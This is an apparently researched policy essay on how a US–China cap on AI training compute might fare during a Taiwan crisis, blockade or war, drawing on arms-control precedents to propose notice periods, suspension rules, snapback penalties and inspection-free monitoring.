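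There is less evidence about how attacks on data centres would affect a cap, because no two major AI powers have ever fought a war. Even the threat of attack could harm a cap. A government that expected missiles or saboteurs would want to spread its chips among many small, secret sites, which would break the MIRI draft's rule on declared facilities. Foreign inspectors could not tell whether the country was protecting its chips or preparing to cheat. The host might also refuse inspections, as Russia did after Ukraine struck its bomber bases, because an enemy could use the list of declared data centres to choose targets.

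### Three kinds of crisis

A short crisis, a long blockade and a war would affect a compute cap in different ways. The entries in the table are inferences, based mainly on the order in which parts of New START stopped operating and on what China stopped in 2022 and 2024.

| Part of a cap | Short crisis, lasting weeks | Long blockade, lasting months | Open war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council meetings | Stop, perhaps for a year or more | Stop | Stop |
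| Inspectors on site | Leave China, may return | Leave both countries | Gone |
| Declarations | Probably continue | Probably lapse | End |
| Cameras and controls on chips | Continue if the host leaves them on | Doubtful | Host removes them |
| Satellites | Continue | Continue | Continue, but also used to find targets |
| Count of chips | Little change | Frozen in the West, growing in China | Unreliable |
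| Ceiling on training | Holds | May hold for a while, unchecked | Probably ends |

**A short crisis** would look like August 2022, when China held military exercises around Taiwan. Chip deliveries would hardly change, neither army would have time to train a new model, and both governments would still have reason to want the cap. The damage would come afterwards, in the months or years before meetings and inspections resumed, when each side would grow less sure of what the other was training and the cap might slowly fail.

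**A long blockade** would be closer to Russia's war in Ukraine, with the United States supplying Taiwan and trying not to fight China directly. Russia broadly kept to New START's limits during that war, but it had little wish for a much larger force. In a blockade, by contrast, the value of AI chips would change every month. Washington would lose its chip supply, and China's share would grow. Washington would probably respond with sanctions and tighter chip controls, giving Beijing less reason to keep a bargain that promised it access to technology. A compute cap might last if both governments expected the blockade to end soon.

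**Open war** never tested the treaties compared here, because the United States never fought the Soviet Union or Russia directly. In 2011 the UN's International Law Commission concluded that a war does not automatically end treaties between the countries fighting it, but governments may not act accordingly.

Two examples from the Second World War involve rules about how to fight, not limits on numbers of weapons. Germany and Britain had accepted the 1925 ban on using poison gas, and neither used it on the battlefield against the other, because gas promised little and each expected retaliation in kind. Both had also accepted a 1936 rule that submarines must see to the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking it. A German submarine broke that rule on the first day of Britain's war. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States, which was also bound by the rule, ordered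 its submarines to ignore it. The rule stood in the way of something the German and American navies badly wanted to do.

A ceiling on training would probably fail as the submarine rule did. A government that expected to gain from a new model would not hold back for fear that its enemy would train one too, because it would assume the enemy already was. The pledge to keep humans in charge of military decisions has a better chance, because commanders are not eager to hand over control of a war. But the pledge does not limit chips, and outsiders could not check whether governments were keeping it.

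### Would shared danger hold a cap together?

The case for expecting a cap to collapse rests on two precedents. China suspended climate talks with the United States in 2022 and nuclear talks in 2024, although climate change threatens both countries and a nuclear war would destroy them both. Each time, the wish to punish Washington outweighed the shared danger. The danger may even have made suspending the talks a better way to put pressure on Washington, which was keen to have them. On this view, China would halt inspections under a compute cap for the same reason, and the cap would not last without them.

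The Center for American Progress disagrees, arguing that the two governments do not need to trust each other, only to understand what they risk if they lose control of advanced AI. The Communist Party's priority is staying in power, which an AI system that caused national chaos could threaten. Beijing may also worry more about an American laboratory rushing out a dangerous model than about its own companies. In that case, China would benefit greatly from American restraint and would be foolish to give it up over an arms sale. Singer notes that a model built in either country could also be misused to cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

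Each side has chosen examples that suit it. The climate talks that China suspended in 2022 had no immediate effect on anyone's emissions, so China gave up little by suspending them in protest. A cap already in force would be different, because ending it could speed up a rival's AI programme within weeks. The launch notices that Russia and China kept sending during their quarrels with Washington are a closer parallel, and they show that a state can cooperate with a rival on a danger it takes seriously even during a bitter dispute. But keeping to a cap in a war could require a great sacrifice, while sending a launch notice requires almost none.

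Much therefore depends on how frightened of AI the two leaders are. There is little sign yet that this fear outweighs their rivalry. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September, and his Commerce Department tightened chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Xi speaks regularly about keeping AI under human control, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think it debatable whether he believes that human-level AI is close. Governments that signed a cap would presumably be more worried than this. Even then, the MIRI draft acknowledges, leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and racing themselves. A crisis would force them to make that choice when they knew least about what the other side was doing.

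A cap might also make a Taiwan crisis slightly less likely. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that if Chinese leaders believed they were falling irrevocably behind in AI, they would have an extra reason to cut off the island's chips. A cap on both countries would weaken that reason, although China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race and would remain. But if the cap began to fail and Beijing feared that the United States would race ahead, Taiwan's factories would be an obvious place to stop it.

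## Treaty terms meant to survive a crisis

Negotiators of a compute cap could agree in advance on what each government may do during a crisis over Taiwan, even though they could not prevent one. The arms control treaties left much of this unsettled. New START's inspections stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and no rule set a deadline for resuming them. Other agreements have included terms that might help, with mixed results.

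### How long a notice period should be

If a treaty allows withdrawal but sets no notice period, the default under general treaty law is twelve months. Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *Exit Clauses*, note that more than half of the agreements in one large sample depart from this default. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, compared 86 agreements and found longer notice periods where states had more reason to cheat. A long notice period stops a state from leaving as soon as it sees an advantage, so by this reasoning a compute cap should have one.

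Finke proposes a notice period of only four months for withdrawal, because he worries that a country outside the agreement could obtain enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data centre. Members would then need to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site would take twelve. Most of the 86 agreements require longer notice than Finke proposes, with four months at the 28th percentile.

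Gan's model of a pause offers a rough test. Suppose the leading country keeps to the cap throughout a notice period while a rival six months behind does research at full speed. The rival could be a country outside the treaty, or a member that gave notice and began cheating the same day. The table gives the time left, once the leader is free to restart, before the rival catches up.

| When notice begins | Rival's catch-up time | Left after 4 months' notice | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
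|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.0 months | 8.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Month 12 | 8.6 months | 4.6 | 2.6 | Overtaken |
| Month 24 | 5.7 months | 1.7 | Overtaken | Overtaken |
| Start, rival has equal computing power | 4.4 months | 0.4 | Overtaken | Overtaken |

Finke's figure passes in every row, but by less than two weeks if the rival has as many chips as the leader. The six months' notice in the ABM and INF treaties fails late in the pause, and the twelve months in the MIRI draft fails almost from the start. The catch-up times come from an illustrative example, and an outsider that still had to build its data centre would need longer to catch up.

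A long notice period is therefore safe only if inspectors stay until the end of it. A compute agreement could require this and release the other members from their duties at once if the departing state shuts inspectors out. The general law on treaty breaches is too slow to provide that release, since it normally gives the accused state at least three months to object.

### Fixed terms and open-ended ones

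Most treaties have an end date. In the random sample of UN-registered agreements described in *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos 2016), more than 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones had one. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, an earlier study, found that states choose fixed terms more often when the future is uncertain, because an end date insures them against a bargain that turns out badly.

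Because the future of AI is very uncertain, Finke recommends a term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke sees a drawback in any fixed end date, because companies that expect a cap to lapse will use the remaining time to prepare and will lobby against renewal.

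A treaty's end date may also fall in the middle of a crisis. New START expired in February 2026 although neither government had given notice of withdrawal, so an open-ended version might have lasted longer. That version would still have lacked inspections, and Washington might have left anyway over China. A compute agreement could renew automatically at the end of each fixed term unless a member objected in writing some months before. If a crisis then kept delegates from meeting, the cap would stay in force.

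The ceiling would also need regular changes as algorithms improve. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for this, including an annual conference in Geneva and revisions every couple of months. Meetings are among the first things to stop in a crisis, so negotiators could instead write a schedule into the treaty that applies unless members vote to change it. If a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP fell by a factor of three each year, the rate of algorithmic progress that the MIRI draft cites, it would reach about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years. The schedule might turn out wrong, and a lower ceiling is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden computing capacity to be the first part of verification to fail as thresholds come down.

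### Exit rules that tighten in war

Under Article 20 of the 1997 landmine ban, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, has a similar rule.

Ukraine ran into this rule in 2025, when its president signed a decree on 29 June to leave the Ottawa Convention. The Foreign Ministry, quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025), said that Russia's mass use of mines had given it an "asymmetric advantage" that nobody could have foreseen when Ukraine joined. Within days a member of parliament, Fedir Venislavskyi, acknowledged that the war would keep the withdrawal from taking effect after the usual six months, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Withdrawal from the Ottawa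 Convention involves key procedural hurdles for Ukraine* (2025). Ukraine then passed a law suspending the convention instead, relying on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances, as Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reported.

*Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention does not apply in armed conflict. Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, was less sure. He wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that the war might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, although no international tribunal has accepted that plea since the Vienna Convention entered into force. He also considered the argument Russia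 used to suspend the CFE Treaty, that a state with the right to withdraw must also have the right to suspend. That argument would not help Ukraine, because its suspension, like a withdrawal, could not take effect until the war ended.

Switzerland and a few other states objected formally. In December 2025, after negotiations that Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* called challenging, the parties concluded that the convention does not permit suspension, but they could not force Ukraine to agree. It is harder to say whether the rule affected what Ukraine did with mines. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) noted in October that there was no information about any use by Ukraine.

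The wartime rule did not stop the five other states that left that year, because they were at peace. If anything, it gave them a reason to leave before a war started. A similar rule in a compute cap could encourage early withdrawal in the same way. As tension over Taiwan rose, Washington and Beijing would both know that they could not leave once fighting began, and either might give notice as a precaution. Kolb worries that such rules may also discourage states from joining.

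A milder version would delay only hasty withdrawals. If a government gave notice in the first 60 days of an armed clash, for example, the notice period could start once the 60 days were over. The government could still leave during a long war.

### Penalties that need no vote

The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran after the 2015 nuclear deal but included a way to restore them, known as snapback. If a participant in the deal complained of significant non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but under snapback it could instead veto the resolution that would keep them lifted.

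Britain, France and Germany began the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, two months after the bombing of its nuclear sites. They had offered to wait if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

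Snapback worked, but it did not bring Iran back into compliance. Russia and China called the step invalid, and at the end of 2025 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment sites. The timing was partly an accident of drafting, because the right to use snapback was about to expire in October 2025 and the Europeans had to act or lose it. The United States had tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but most of the Security Council replied that it no longer had the right.

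According to Koremenos, written penalties are less common in security agreements than in economic or human rights ones. Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes leave them out on purpose to keep their flexibility, relying on a shared understanding that punishment is possible. Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Sanctions would do little to deter Washington or Beijing, but the reversed veto could be useful in a compute agreement. The MIRI draft requires consensus before inspectors can make a short-notice visit to a suspected site, so the suspected state can block it. If the visit went ahead unless the council agreed to stop it, one state could not block it alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a rule of this kind, under which three quarters of its executive council must vote to stop a challenge inspection. No state has ever requested one, so the rule is untested.

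Any automatic penalty should depend on events that both sides can see, such as a refused visit or a missed declaration. Suspicion would be a bad trigger because analysts make more mistakes in a crisis, and the penalty would take effect before anyone had corrected them.

### Checks that continue without visitors

The International Atomic Energy Agency has cameras, more than 23,000 seals and 400 radiation and other sensors at nuclear sites. Iran's case shows how long such equipment can last after relations break down. When Iran cut back inspections in February 2021, it left the agency's cameras running but kept the recordings, which it promised to hand over if sanctions ended. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the cameras, and the agency never got a full record of the months in between.

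Sealed recording is still a good idea for data centres if the host does not hold the only copy. Monitoring devices could send encrypted logs to a third country, which would release them to inspectors after the crisis. A government that expected the inspectors back would then have less reason to cheat while they were away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes devices for this, including power sensors and taps on the cables between chips. They could be fitted to existing chips, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work are available now, but only intelligence work needs no help from the other government.

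States can also exchange data without visiting each other. Under START I, the two sides shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted in test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests a parallel in the information cloud companies already collect about their customers' work.

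Notices of missile launches outlasted New START's other exchanges because a separate agreement covered them and they protected the sender. Some notices about computing would protect the sender too. Suppose China moved 50,000 chips out of a coastal data centre because it feared an attack. American satellite images would show the site going cold, and analysts might suspect a secret training project. China could prevent that suspicion by sending a short message beforehand through the channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026.

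Using inspectors from third states has a discouraging precedent. The Korean armistice of 1953 set up a commission of Swedes, Swiss, Poles and Czechoslovaks to check that neither side brought in reinforcements. Each side had chosen two of the four countries and distrusted the other two. The American-led command in the South ended the inspections there in 1956, though the armistice survived. Inspectors whom both sides accepted would do better. They would address Putin's complaint that New START's inspectors worked for Ukraine's allies, and Taiwan might let them into chip factories that it would close to Chinese inspectors. But a host that feared an attack would still worry about what they reported, so they might have to report only whether a site complied.

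### Suspending and resuming

The average agreement in Koremenos's sample has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause, which would let a member set aside some duties temporarily without leaving the treaty. New START let a party temporarily exempt sites from inspection, and Russia used this provision to exempt all of its sites. Russia later suspended the treaty. The United States and Russia disagreed about whether this was legal, and there was no rule for how a suspension should end.

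A compute agreement could let a member suspend visits and meetings, but never the ceiling or the declarations. Suspensions would have to be short, perhaps two months at most, because in Gan's example a gap of just over five months made cooperation impossible even at the start of a pause. The other side could suspend only the same duties in return, as the United States did with the CFE Treaty in 2011. Inspections would restart on a fixed date without a new agreement, beginning with extra visits. If the host still refused them, the refusal would count as notice of withdrawal.

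The objection to such a clause is that governments would use it, and would face milder consequences for a permitted suspension than for a forbidden one. That is a good reason to keep suspension out of a humanitarian rule like the landmine ban. The objection is weaker for a bargain between two great powers, since Russia suspended two treaties that gave it no right to do so. A two-month suspension would not have satisfied Russia in 2022, when it wanted inspectors gone for as long as the war lasted. But the United States would have known within two months that the inspectors were not coming back, and would have had an agreed response.

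### A separate technical channel

New START required its commission to meet at least twice a year, but Russia stopped attending. A duty to meet is evidently not enough to keep technical talks going during disputes over other issues.

The 1960 treaty between India and Pakistan on sharing the Indus rivers set up a commission of engineers, which outlasted the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999. Both countries needed the water and wanted predictable rules for it. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in an attack unrelated to the rivers. India responded by declaring the treaty "in abeyance", a status its text does not mention.

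For a compute cap, a promise not to suspend the channel over Taiwan would probably do little. Using the channel for work that Beijing values, such as warnings about stolen models or AI accidents, might help more, because China has usually kept up the cooperation it needs when it cut off other contacts. Closing a permanent office in a third country, with technical staff from both sides, would also be harder than canceling a meeting.

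### Easy exit and hard exit

Governments sign more readily when they know they can leave. Before the European Union expanded in 2004, the countries about to join campaigned for an exit clause in case they came to dislike EU policies. But members also commit less when they can leave. In the economic model of *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), the possibility that a state will leave makes close cooperation less worthwhile from the start.

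Making a treaty harder to leave does not always deter states from joining. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental treaties and found that states were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods. A long notice period delays a state's own exit, but also protects it from others leaving suddenly. The evidence is thin, because only about two per cent of the treaties required more than twelve months' notice. Members of an environmental treaty also have less to fear from each other than rivals in AI would.

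A more serious drawback of making a treaty hard to leave is that a government that wants to be free of a limit may cheat instead. Russia did this when it secretly built the 9M729 missile rather than leave the INF Treaty. The MIRI draft would make open withdrawal far more damaging to a state by taking away its chips. A government facing that loss would have a strong reason to train AI in secret, especially if a crisis had already sent the inspectors home. A treaty should therefore penalize open withdrawal less than detected cheating.

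Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, partly because states have used such clauses controversially. Dropping it seems a mistake for a cap that has to survive a crisis. The United States or China might want to leave because of the other, and without a lawful exit it could only cheat or openly stop complying.

### What a clause can still do

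These terms largely fail to bind a great power that has decided to leave. Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005) quotes the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, who writes that exit clauses "do not require the consent or approval of other states". Bush used one to leave the ABM Treaty as planned. Japan gave two years' notice under the Washington Naval Treaty after its navy had already asked for the battleship *Yamato*.

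But a delay can last until voters replace the government that wanted to leave. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. The agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice, so the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, near the end of Trump's first term (Huikuri 2023). Joe Biden had won the election held the day before, and he brought the country back after 107 days. When Trump gave notice again in 2025, the three-year bar had expired and he had to wait only a year.

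North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, reversed the decision during the notice period, and did not leave until 2003. Treaty law allows a state to take back its notice at any time before the withdrawal takes effect. The exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 lasted about a week, so a government that gave notice in anger during a similar crisis would have months to reconsider after it ended.

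Notice also warns the other side. Monitoring at the minimum level in Gan's example would probably miss a secret breakout, but when a state gives notice, the other side knows for certain that it intends to leave. The departing state also remains responsible for any violations before its exit takes effect, as Helfer (2010) notes in *Exiting Custom*.

Some terms can give the remaining members time to respond without relying on the leaving state's good faith. The MIRI draft would let its council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no member could build up a stockpile and then leave. The draft is also stricter about sales of chipmaking equipment than about sales of chips, because chips wear out or become outdated in a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for a country long after that country leaves the treaty.
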